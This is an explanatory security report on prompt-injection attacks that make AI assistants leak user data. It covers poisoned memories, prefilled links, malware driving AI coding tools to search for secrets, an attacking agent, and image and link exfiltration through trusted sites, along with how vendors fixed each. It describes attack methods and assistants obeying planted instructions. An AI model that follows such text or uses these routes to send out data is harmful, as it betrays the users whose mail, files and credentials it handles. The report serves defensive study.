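One view is that these are ordinary software flaws. Microsoft's advisory classifies CoSnitch as command injection, a category much older than AI assistants that covers programs that let outside text become part of a command. On this view, the software presented the request to the model as Dana's, and the model carried it out. She is entitled to send her own data wherever she likes. A programmer might have good reasons to send her mailbox contents to a server the assistant doesn't recognize, and would be annoyed if it refused.

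The other view is that a resistant model should judge the request itself as well as its label. A request to find a password and put it in the address of an unfamiliar website is odd, whoever seems to have made it. Models can sometimes detect this, as ChatGPT's research agent did when one of Radware's early emails posed as the user's own request. In Reprompt, Copilot applied a similar but weaker form of judgement when it required a reason.

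How much a model should question its user depends partly on how rare these attacks are. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 requests to send private data to an unfamiliar site is planted, and that a model questions 90% of the planted requests and 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would question about 100 genuine ones and, on average, 0.9 planted ones. More than 99% of its questions would be unnecessary, and users would soon learn to click through them. Now suppose the software marks requests that came from a link, and half the marked requests to send out private data are planted. At the same error rates, about 99% of the model's questions about these requests would be justified. A correct label therefore helps even a model that relies on its own judgement.

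The prefilled links are weak evidence that models resist prompt injection poorly. Copilot and Rovo failed to recognise an attack after their own software had labelled the planted text as the user's, which removed the best clue. Reprompt and RovoBlast do show that neither model could be relied on as a backup when the label was wrong, which matters to anyone counting on several layers of defence.

The memory cases count more heavily against the models because the attack began with text from outside. When ChatGPT and Copilot followed instructions in a web page to save something to memory, they were obeying a stranger in what should have been plain tool output, which instruction-hierarchy training exists to prevent. Obeying the memory in later conversations is a different failure, since by then the software was presenting the text as trusted. Gemini's case falls in between, because its safeguard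 seems to have stopped immediate writes to memory and failed only when the user's reply appeared to authorise one.

Even the memory writes do not prove that the training was weak. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has explained what information its model had about the source of the text, and ChatGPT's different behaviour with documents and web pages suggests that OpenAI had not yet protected every route.

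### Keeping the label, or asking the user

The direct remedy is to record where text came from and keep that record attached to the text. If Dana opened a link that filled in a request, the software would still mark the request as outside text after she pressed Enter. If her assistant saved a memory while reading a web page, the memory would carry the name of that page, and the assistant would later treat it as information and not as an instruction. Security engineers call such a mark a taint label. Varonis lists the lack of taint labels among Rovo's weaknesses.

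The software can show a label to the model, which can then treat the text more cautiously. But if models give tags as little weight as Ye and colleagues found, a more accurate label may help less than it should. The software can also act on the label directly, for example by refusing to let text from a link start a search of the mailbox, which works even if the model is fooled.

Labels are hard to enforce once texts mix. Dana's summary draws on fourteen emails, one of them from the stranger. If the summary counts as outside text, anything the assistant does next may depend on the stranger's words, and a strict system would have to restrict all of it. If it doesn't, an instruction can lose its label by passing through the summary, as happened with Gemini. Microsoft's research system FIDES tracks information with roughly this kind of label. The accounts of Reprompt, CoSnitch and RovoBlast don't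 include a test of such a system, so they support using labels only by showing what happened without them.

Rehberger recommends that the software ask the user before using any sensitive tool once untrusted text has entered a conversation, and that it always ask before saving a new memory. He also suggests limiting how many memories an assistant can save at once, since he had planted dozens in one go. A notice after the fact, such as ChatGPT's "Memory updated", is a weaker protection because it works only if the user reads it and then checks what was saved.

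The best evidence on confirmation comes from later attacks on Gemini. The study *Invitation Is All You Need!* (August 2025) demonstrated fourteen attacks on Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some used the delayed technique. Google then tightened its rules. SafeBreach, a security company that had taken part in the study, later tried the technique again and reported in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that Gemini refused every time. SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts, but its result allows a before-and-after comparison for the attack the defence was built to stop.

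SafeBreach then found a way around it. Its researcher inferred that the check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last question, and allowed an action if Gemini had asked permission for it and the user had said yes. He planted text in a phone notification that made Gemini ask the user a harmless question and, alongside it, request permission in a form she was unlikely to notice or understand. When she answered the harmless question, the check counted her answer as permission for the action.

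This let him save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. His team's earlier delayed attacks had failed to do either, and he suspected that Google guarded these features more strictly. The user had said yes, but she hadn't meant to approve either action. Because Google ties Gemini's memory to the user's whole account, a notification on her phone could also affect the assistant on her computer.

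The question was a weak safeguard because the model wrote it, so anyone who could influence the model could influence what the user thought she was approving. A separate window, drawn by the software and showing the exact sentence about to enter memory, would be harder to misuse. The user would still have to read it, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts. Users may be more likely to catch a bad memory, because a new memory is usually one short sentence and an assistant doesn't need to save one every few minutes.

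SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. Google had used a model-level defence to fix a weakness in a confirmation check, the reverse of the usual approach. The new classifier may well be effective, but SafeBreach doesn't report trying to get past it.

Gavish writes that Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with a given defence turned on and then off. That comparison could show how many unwanted memory writes each defence prevents, but Gavish gives no results.

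## Did models refuse to hand over the data?

Models sometimes refused. In August 2025, malware prompted AI coding tools to help it find secrets, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. In early 2026, Claude models refused instructions that an attacker had planted in two public software projects. Experiments on older models suggest that refusals depend heavily on how suspicious a request looks, which the attacker controls. Newer models seem harder to fool, but all 13 models in a large public contest complied with some attacks.

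A recorded refusal is the best public evidence that a model itself resisted an attack. An attack can also fail because of a filter, a network error or a clumsy injection, but a refusal shows that the text reached the model and the model declined to act on it. Few such records exist because people's conversations with assistants are private. The August 2025 malware left some because it published the data it had collected, which investigators could then read.

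### Malware that asked AI tools for secrets

In late August 2025, someone used a stolen credential to release altered versions of Nx, a set of programming tools. Malware in these versions took passwords and access keys from developers' computers and posted them on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, under the victims' accounts. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counts 2,349 distinct stolen credentials, about half of which still worked when the company checked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub keys to make thousands of private code collections public.

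AI tools played a smaller part in the theft. If the malware found Claude Code, Gemini or Amazon Q on a computer, it started the tool with permission prompts switched off and asked it to list files likely to be of interest. The malware then uploaded the files itself. With the prompts off, the owner could not refuse the request, so only the model's judgement and the tool's fixed limits could block it.

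GitGuardian reports that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems but obtained the intended list on only 95. It suggests that many tools refused, and says that some explicitly declined to run what looked like a search for passwords. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which separates the causes of failure, supports a refusal rate much lower than the overall failure rate of about three in four. In Wiz's sample of victims, Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. At Claude's rate, refusals would explain at most about 90 of the 271 failures that GitGuardian counted.

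Many of the other failures had mundane causes, such as accounts that had run out of credit or tools with faulty login details. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because the tool could, by default, open only files in its working folder. This fixed rule stopped Gemini about as often as the model's judgement stopped Claude.

Even when a tool complied, it often gave the attacker little of use. In many cases it searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz examined roughly 20,000 files and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. Ordinary code, which didn't need a model to comply, caused most of the damage.

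The attacker kept changing the request during the attack. Wiz found three versions, while Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* cites an analysis that found at least four. Okta's paper describes the changes as a fight against the tools' guardrails and unpredictability. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, and Wiz saw tools refuse because of that wording. An attacker who tested the request beforehand would probably have done better.

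Because the malware prompted the tools directly, its request appeared to come from the user, as did those in the prefilled links that worked on Copilot and Rovo. The refusals therefore show that a model will sometimes decline a harmful-looking request from its apparent user, but not that it can recognise a stranger's instructions in an email. They are still impressive in one respect, because a developer might well ask for a list of her own configuration files.

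Someone tried the same approach in 2026. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a compromised version of an editor extension for the security scanner Trivy. Malicious code in the extension tried to use the developer's AI coding agent to collect and send out sensitive information. The entry does not report how often agents refused.

### Passwords and less sensitive data

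Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, ran a controlled study that varied one part of the request for data and kept the rest the same. They used AgentDojo, a widely used test in which agents carry out simulated office, travel and banking tasks. They gave a banking agent 16 tasks, such as paying a bill or updating an address, and planted a request in the material it read to email some of the customer's data to an outsider.

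The researchers tried four requests on each of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. One request was for the account balance and address, one was for the password alone, and two were for the password together with one or two other items. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of the data leaked.

Of the six models, only Llama 4 ever complied with the request for the password alone. The request without a password worked 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% of the time on Llama 4. Across all four requests, most models leaked some data about 20% of the time on average.

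When the request combined the password with one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 3 of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in 2 (12.5%). With two other items, every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked the password at least sometimes. The counts are small and the pattern is somewhat inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 leaked the password in the first combination but not in the second. Still, several models that never revealed a password when it was requested alone did so when it was requested along with other items.

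In a typical partial refusal, the model gave the customer's account balance but replied that sharing her password would be a security risk. It gave the balance to a stranger, so its refusal depended on how sensitive the data was rather than on who was asking. Alizadeh and colleagues think this behaviour probably comes from safety training, which would make sense, since a model should be careful with passwords whoever asks.

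In further tests, the researchers classed passwords, passport numbers and card numbers as highly sensitive, and account balances and occupations as less so. The results were similar. Dana's salary is more like an account balance than a password, so a model of that generation might have sent it out while withholding her password.

The study also tested defences for GPT-4o on a larger set of 48 tasks. Without a defence, 11.4% of attacks worked. An injection classifier reduced the attack success rate to 1.5%, but the agent then completed only 48% of its ordinary tasks, down from 81%. Giving the agent only the tools its task required reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% without lowering completion of ordinary tasks, although the same defence had lowered completion on the original 16 tasks.

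### The same leak in different words

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) kept the data the same and changed only how the planted text presented the leak. The agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret, which it was told not to reveal to the user or send anywhere except one trusted address. Its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing could really leak. Rahman and Kim paired each attack with a matching harmless page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret with the harmless page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

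The first tests used ten kinds of fairly obvious attack, including direct orders, hidden text and fake policy notices. The next tests used pages that presented the leak as a routine part of the task or made the destination look trustworthy.

| Model | Obvious attacks that worked | Reworded attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
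| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o resisted all 200 obvious attacks, so a test that included only those would have made it look safe. But two of the reworded pages worked on it every time. Mistral is the exception in the table, perhaps because it already resisted so little that there was less resistance for the new wording to reduce.

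The averages depend on which wordings the researchers chose. Their five paraphrases of one of the two strongest attacks had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three such wordings would succeed about 96% of the time. Paraphrases of the other attack averaged only 14%. When the researchers wrote thirteen new pages, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials, although some of the requests looked innocent and the researchers had expected some of the pages to work.

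Rahman and Kim also tested whether the instruction to keep the secret confidential was causing the refusals. Removing it made little difference. The obvious attacks still failed every time, and the success rate of the reworded ones rose only from 32% to 38%, well within the variation between runs. GPT-4o seems to have ignored text that looked like an outside command and followed text that looked like part of its task. Ye and colleagues had found something similar when they varied how much an injected command sounded like the user.

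The models could recognise the attacks. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret, it flagged all 80 pages that they showed it from the reworded set and none of the clean ones. The same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials when it was summarising. The comparison is a little unfair, because the detector's instructions described what to look for and the attackers had not tried to fool it. A generic detector would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about it.

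Telling the agent what to look for also helped. When its instructions forbade sending the secret "in any form" and listed ways it might do this, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 32% to zero. When the researchers kept the list but dropped "in any form", the rate rose to 49%, so the defence depended too much on one phrase to be reliable.

Training a model against injection didn't solve the problem either. Rahman and Kim tested a version of Llama 3.1 trained with SecAlign, a published method that uses pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The trained model resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed every time. But the reworded attacks worked on the trained model 32.5% of the time. SecAlign's developers designed the training to make models follow text instructions safely, not to protect secrets while using tools, so this result shows only that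 the training did not carry over to a new task.

Two other defences reduced the rate to zero. One was an allowlist of destinations. The other split the agent in two, so that the part reading the web page never had the secret. Rahman and Kim point out that these zeros follow largely from how the defences work.

### ChatGPT held and Grok didn't

Rahman and Kim also tried several of their reworded pages on the ChatGPT product. They used their own account and a made-up secret, and asked ChatGPT to summarise each page. ChatGPT did not disclose the secret in any of the 48 valid trials. With some pages it wrote the summary and ignored the planted instruction, and with one it explicitly refused to disclose it.

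This is evidence of resistance in a deployed product, but Rahman and Kim couldn't identify what caused it. ChatGPT may have been running a different model from the GPT-4o they had tested directly, which seems likely since GPT-4o dates from 2024. Other possible causes are a stricter system prompt, an injection classifier, or a browsing tool that cleans the text it fetches. They also checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, which may be the easiest leak to filter, and did not connect a mailbox or any other private source. Even for this kind of leak, 48 trials without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

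Grok, xAI's assistant, did worse in the same month. Researchers at Adversa AI showed that when a user asked Grok to summarise a web page, text planted in the page could make it send the user's data to an outsider. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) lists the data as the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The attacker hid the instructions from scanning, and the model followed them. The user didn't click on anything and saw no warning.

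The researchers told xAI about the leak in June 2026. Grok was still leaking the data when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on 20 August. Five days later, Arntz reported that the researchers had withheld the full details because xAI had taken no action.

The case is weak evidence about injection classifiers, because a scanner couldn't read the instructions. It is stronger evidence against the model, which could read them. A careful model should treat any request to send a user's conversation history to an unfamiliar website as suspicious, whatever its source. But neither account identifies a documented defence that should have made Grok refuse, so the leak can't show that a particular kind of training failed. Vendors also differ in how they respond. OpenAI had stopped Radware's attack on ChatGPT's research agent within about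 seven weeks of the report, while xAI had apparently changed nothing after a similar period.

The researchers used the same technique to make Gemini write material it normally refuses to write. That result concerns Gemini's content rules, not data theft. According to Arntz, Gemini has since improved but is still partly vulnerable.

### Do newer models see through the disguise?

The experiments suggest that models are more likely to refuse a request the more suspicious it looks. ShadowLeak fits this pattern, because ChatGPT's research agent refused Radware's plain requests and complied with a more plausible one. If the pattern holds for current models, those that refuse blunt attacks should still comply with better-disguised ones. Some of the best evidence against this prediction comes from an attacker that was apparently an AI agent.

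In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public software projects. It described itself as a security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Most of its attacks exploited ordinary flaws in automated build systems, but a few targeted the projects' AI assistants. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) describes an attempt to manipulate Claude Code, which was reviewing proposed changes to a project called ambient-code. The attacker replaced the project's instruction file with one containing instructions for Claude to alter a document and post a false approval.

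Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the project's maintainers. The attacker then submitted a subtler version that presented similar instructions as normal review policy. Claude refused again. In its logged reasoning, it identified the file as malicious and decided to write an honest review. The project's software had loaded the file as trusted instructions, so Claude had to question a request that was labeled as trusted. Copilot and Rovo had failed to do this when requests came through prefilled links.

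The project also limited which commands Claude could run. Sharma notes that Claude couldn't have changed files even if it had believed the instructions. But it could post comments, so its own judgement may have been the only thing that stopped it from posting the false approval.

Claude had an advantage that Dana's assistant lacks. It was asked to review an outsider's proposed change, and the change showed that the outsider had just rewritten the instructions. That task is closer to what Rahman and Kim's detector does than to summarising a mailbox. The second attack was subtler than the first, but Claude was already looking for problems.

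The same account also attacked Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that the account planted instructions in two bug reports, which a Claude-based tool read to assign them to the right team. One told Claude to label every open report, and the other told it to edit a file that controls who reviews the code. Claude recognised both as attempts to manipulate it and carried on with its task. These attacks were very blunt, openly telling Claude to ignore all previous instructions, so the refusals don't test the pattern much. The attacker did run code in another Datadog project, but through an ordinary programming flaw rather than by manipulating Claude.

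These four planted texts contained instructions to make unauthorised changes to a project, not to disclose private data. A model may recognise such changes as wrong more easily than a request to look something up and pass it on. Hamsen and colleagues warn that newer models are less prone to injection but not immune, citing Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against Claude Opus 4.6 about 22% of the time. Researchers have also got Claude to send out users' files, in cases that depended on its tools having network access.

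*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios involved using tools, writing code or operating a computer. Contestants tried to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

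These figures are much lower than those in the studies of older models, although the tasks and attackers differed too much for a direct comparison. The choice of model also matters, since attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. These results and Irarrázaval's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a disguise that worked on GPT-4o may well fail on a current model.

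But attacks sometimes succeeded against even the strongest model, and some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. The pattern therefore seems to hold in a weaker form. Newer models detect more disguises, so it is harder for attackers to find one that works, but they still can.

That same February, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, someone reportedly used prompt injection against a Claude-based tool that sorted bug reports for Cline, a coding assistant. Together with a flaw in the project's build system, this gave the attacker credentials for publishing Cline's software, and on 17 February someone used one to release an unauthorised version. Ten days later, Claude refused to comply with an attack on Datadog's tool, which did much the same job. The outcomes may have differed because of the model version, the wording of the attack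 or the surrounding software. Datadog's tool had no access to sensitive secrets, so the attacker couldn't have obtained any even if Claude had complied.

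## Did blocking images and links in the answer stop the leaks?

Blocking images and links stopped the leaks that researchers had reported, but similar leaks kept appearing in products that lacked the block or made exceptions to it. The most complete fix seems to have lasted best. GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images in August 2025, and nobody appears to have reported a leak through images there since. OpenAI and Microsoft kept images and tried to filter out the dangerous ones, but researchers got past both companies' filters more than once. None of the published accounts of these fixes mentions a change to the model itself.

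### How a displayed answer sends data

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which an image is a short description followed by a web address. When the chat software displays the answer, the browser fetches the image without asking the user, which sends any private data in the address to whoever runs the website. The assistant can leak data this way without any tools. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user may not notice it.

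Data leaks through images have been public knowledge since April 2023, when *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) described a demonstration by Roman Samoilenko. An ordinary link can leak data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

Vendors have used three fixed rules against these leaks. They act at different points, so they have different gaps.

| Rule | When it acts | What it prevents | What can still leak data |
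|---|---|---|---|
| Content security policy | When the browser is about to load an image | Loading images from unlisted sites | Links that the user clicks, and listed sites that pass data on |
| Link removal | Before the software displays the answer | Images and links with untrusted addresses | Addresses that the filter misses or removes too late |
| Image blocking | When the software builds the page | Loading any image in the answer | Links that the user clicks |

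None of these rules limits what an assistant can send through its tools.

### GitHub turned images off

GitHub's Copilot Chat answers questions about code. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found that he could plant instructions for it in an invisible comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked Copilot to explain the change, it followed the instructions using that user's access to private code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that he extracted access keys and the description of an unpublished security flaw. The leak had a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

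GitHub already had a strict content security policy, which allowed images only from its own sites. GitHub displays outside images on project pages by fetching them through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the reader's behalf. The proxy accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed, so a model can't invent one that contains private data. But Mayraz found that Copilot could reveal private data through its choice of approved images, even though no single address contained any and the browser and proxy both enforced their rules correctly.

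On 14 August 2025, GitHub fixed the leak by completely disabling images in Copilot Chat. It also blocked the use of its proxy to leak users' content, according to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*. Neither account mentions a model-level defence that the planted comment had to get past, so we can't tell from CamoLeak whether such defences work.

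The fix also dealt with only part of what Mayraz had demonstrated. His planted comment could also make Copilot show a link that leaked private code when the user clicked it, or recommend a malicious software package. Neither attack needs an image, and Legit Security doesn't say whether GitHub addressed either one.

### Lists of trusted sites

Salesforce took a less drastic approach with Agentforce, its platform for business assistants that work with customer records. In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed a leak called ForcedLeak, which began with a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce about an enquiry that contained planted instructions, it followed them and put other potential customers' details into an image's address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the severity as 9.4.

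Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the image, but Willison explains that its list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain and received the data on its own server. The list was presumably safe when Salesforce wrote it, and became unsafe without anyone editing it.

Salesforce regained control of the expired site and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The second change matters more because it also covers addresses that nobody has thought of yet. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that, before displaying an answer, Agentforce Chat puts a short notice in place of every address that the customer hasn't marked as trusted. This applies to links as well as images, so users can't click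 through to an untrusted address.

Noma also blamed the model, which it said couldn't distinguish data from instructions. Salesforce's changes didn't address that. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that text in a public enquiry form, the same starting point as in ForcedLeak, could make Agentforce send out sales records by email, without needing an image. Agentforce still followed an outsider's instructions, though it may have become more resistant to injection in the meantime, since neither report counts failed attempts.

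Salesforce offers an injection classifier. PromptArmor describes it as a test version and notes that turning it on appears to let Salesforce train AI on the customer's data, which may deter some companies. It isn't clear that any classifier was running when Noma tested Agentforce, so we can't tell from ForcedLeak how well one would have worked.

Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, had a similar problem with its list. The leak was almost exactly the one that threatens Dana. A user asked for a summary of recent mail, and one unopened message contained planted instructions. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the researchers got the full text of several sensitive emails, and parts of more than 40, from a single answer.

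Superhuman's content security policy blocked unknown sites but allowed a Google site that can store data submitted to it, so a stranger could use that site to collect Dana's mail. Whether a site is safe to allow therefore depends on what outsiders can do there, which is harder to check than who owns it and may change whenever the owner adds a feature.

PromptArmor reported the leak on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first patch on Tuesday, and had patched other parts of its products by 18 December. PromptArmor reported more problems on 5 January 2026, and Superhuman released further patches six days later. PromptArmor doesn't describe the patches or mention any change to the model, but Willison identifies the policy's trust in the Google site as the root cause.

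Correcting that entry would not have been enough, because Superhuman's assistant could also open any web address itself, which allowed data to leave without an image. A sister product, Superhuman Go, loaded images directly from the attacker's own site, so the attack didn't need a trusted site.

Nobody appears to have reported that the route Superhuman fixed has reopened, but the same mistake was soon found at another company. In April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI that its coding agent Codex, which can now also review email, was leaking messages through a displayed image and the same kind of trusted site. OpenAI had by then been checking image addresses in ChatGPT for more than two years. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* says OpenAI has since fixed the leak.

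### ChatGPT's check on each image

Rehberger told OpenAI in early April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through images, and the leak still worked in a live demonstration that December. The next day he noticed a change, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. ChatGPT's web version now checked an image's address with OpenAI's server before displaying it, and didn't load the image if the check found the address unsafe. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, welcomed the fix but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked all images from outside sites.

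Anyone can read a website's content security policy, but OpenAI didn't publish the rules behind its check. Rehberger guessed that the server might look for the address in an index of known web pages. He also hoped that OpenAI hadn't left the decision to a language model alone. If it had, the check would have been a model-level defence, even though it looked like a fixed rule, and an attacker might have been able to write text that got the model to approve the address.

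In Rehberger's first tests, 9 of 36 similar addresses on his own server passed OpenAI's check, and he couldn't tell why only those nine did. Even a choice among approved addresses reveals something to the server's owner. One choice out of nine conveys log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, which is too little to specify a letter of the alphabet, whereas Superhuman's assistant had put whole emails into one address. OpenAI's check therefore made leaks through images much slower and easier to notice, but didn't end them. Rehberger suggested limiting the number of images in each answer, which would have reduced the leak further.

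Rehberger's SpAIware attack exploited a simpler weakness in the check. Each app had to request it, and the Mac app didn't. He found the same gap in the iPhone and Android apps. He had recommended checking addresses on OpenAI's servers before sending the answer to any app. He thought OpenAI might have avoided this so that it could show answers while the model was still writing them.

Researchers kept finding ways around the check even where it ran. Rehberger presented some at a security conference in late 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he used another in August 2025 to extract a user's past chats and stored memories. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says OpenAI tightened the check around that time and stopped those attacks. But in November, Tenable reported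 getting past it again through a trusted intermediary. SecurityWeek says OpenAI patched some of the flaws Tenable found. OpenAI's later rule for agents, which allows automatic requests only to addresses already known to be public, resembles Rehberger's guess from 2023.

During these years, OpenAI was training its models to treat instructions in web pages as having no authority. This was a documented model-level defence, so the later leaks are evidence against it, unlike CamoLeak and ForcedLeak. The weaknesses Tenable found were in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model. In each successful attack, the model followed the planted text before the check failed. But the reports don't include how often the model ignored the text, so they can't show whether the training made the attacks rarer.

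### Google changed what reached the model

Google said in 2025 that Gemini doesn't display outside images, and an independent test by Tenable supports this. Tenable's *The Trifecta* notes that Gemini had changed how it handled outside images and links, so the researchers had to look for another way to get data out.

Yet in June 2025, Noma found that Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies, could leak data through a displayed image. Noma called the leak GeminiJack. An attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, a calendar event or an email. When an employee's routine search brought up the planted text, Gemini looked through the company's files for sensitive terms and put what it found in an image's address. The employee didn't need to click anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.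 Google's rule against outside images evidently didn't cover this product, much as OpenAI's check didn't cover all of its apps.

Unlike the others, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with the systems that index and retrieve documents for the model. It also separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud service for building search tools, which had shared the weakness. Ticong reports in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* that Google also tightened the handling of retrieved content to block hidden instructions.

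Google therefore changed the model's input, while GitHub, Salesforce and OpenAI controlled the output. Neither account says that Google retrained Gemini. The accounts also don't say whether the new handling uses fixed rules, a classifier or both, or whether Google also blocked images in Gemini Enterprise.

If it works, a change of this kind protects users more broadly, because planted text that never reaches the model can't leak data by any route or distort an answer. But outsiders will find it harder to verify. A researcher can see within seconds whether her browser requests an outside image, whereas testing Google's change would mean trying many differently worded documents. Nobody appears to have published such a test or reported that the leak has reopened.

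Changing how an assistant retrieves documents may also take longer. Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025, Google confirmed receipt in August, and Noma published its findings on 8 December. The timeline was shorter at Notion, whose note-taking program has an AI assistant that also leaked data through images. The report of that leak was closed as not applicable on 29 December 2025, and PromptArmor published the leak on 7 January 2026. PromptArmor's *Notion AI Unpatched Data Exfiltration* (2026) records that Notion said the next day it had a fix in production.

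### SearchLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an attack in which researchers sent data out through an image and a trusted Microsoft service. A year later, Varonis showed that a similar leak was possible in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website. The site submitted a request to Copilot as if she had typed it, as in Reprompt. Copilot then searched her mailbox, calendar and files and wrote an answer containing an image. Two fixed rules should have stopped the leak, which could expose emails, meeting details, company documents and the codes that websites send to confirm a login.

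One defense was a filter that made any HTML in Copilot's answer appear as harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot displays its answers piece by piece, and the browser requested the image as soon as its address appeared, so the data had already been sent by the time the filter ran.

This kind of mistake was already known from GitLab Duo, another coding assistant, where Mayraz had found that answers displayed piece by piece could get past a filter. Willison covered the finding in May 2025. GitLab responded by allowing only images and links that point to trusted sites.

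The other rule was the content security policy, which blocked unknown websites but allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can fetch images from other websites, and an attacker could use this feature to pass the data on. The policy couldn't prevent this because it governs requests from the victim's browser, and the request to the other website came from Bing's servers.

Taler notes that the attack needed all of these weaknesses. If the filter had run in time, or if the policy had not trusted Bing, the data would have stayed inside Microsoft's systems. This supports using several layers of defence but also shows that two fixed rules can fail together. Engineers had probably judged each rule adequate on its own, but an attacker needed only one gap in each.

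Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical. However, it scored the flaw only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had exploited it before disclosure.

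Taler doesn't say which of the weaknesses Microsoft fixed. Fixing any one of them would have stopped SearchLeak, but could have left the others available for a different attack. That might explain why Cato's researchers could use Bing again for the image route in ReLeak, which they reported to Microsoft later that summer. Taler recommends filtering answers as the browser displays them, and treating any trusted site that fetches outside addresses as a possible way for data to leave.

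SearchLeak is weak evidence about whether Copilot can recognise instructions in an email, because Microsoft's software presented the planted request as the user's own. It is stronger evidence against channel-level defences. Microsoft prefers fixed rules because they don't depend on a model's judgement, but the rules failed against a combination of old, well-documented web flaws.

### Removing images or filtering them

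If the software never loads an outside image, engineers don't have to decide which images are safe. A filter has to recognise every way of writing an address, run before the browser does anything, and rely on a list that stays correct. In the published cases, blocking all outside images seems to have worked better than filtering them, but the evidence for blocking comes from only one product, GitHub's Copilot Chat. ChatGPT has far more users and probably attracts more researchers, which may explain why they found more ways past its filter.

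Removing images and links can also miss some of the places where the model's text appears. In May 2026, Willison described a leak from Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which loaded when the user opened the message, so blocking images in the chat window would not have stopped the leak. In December 2024, Rehberger reported that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app, and he warned that mobile apps often have this flaw.

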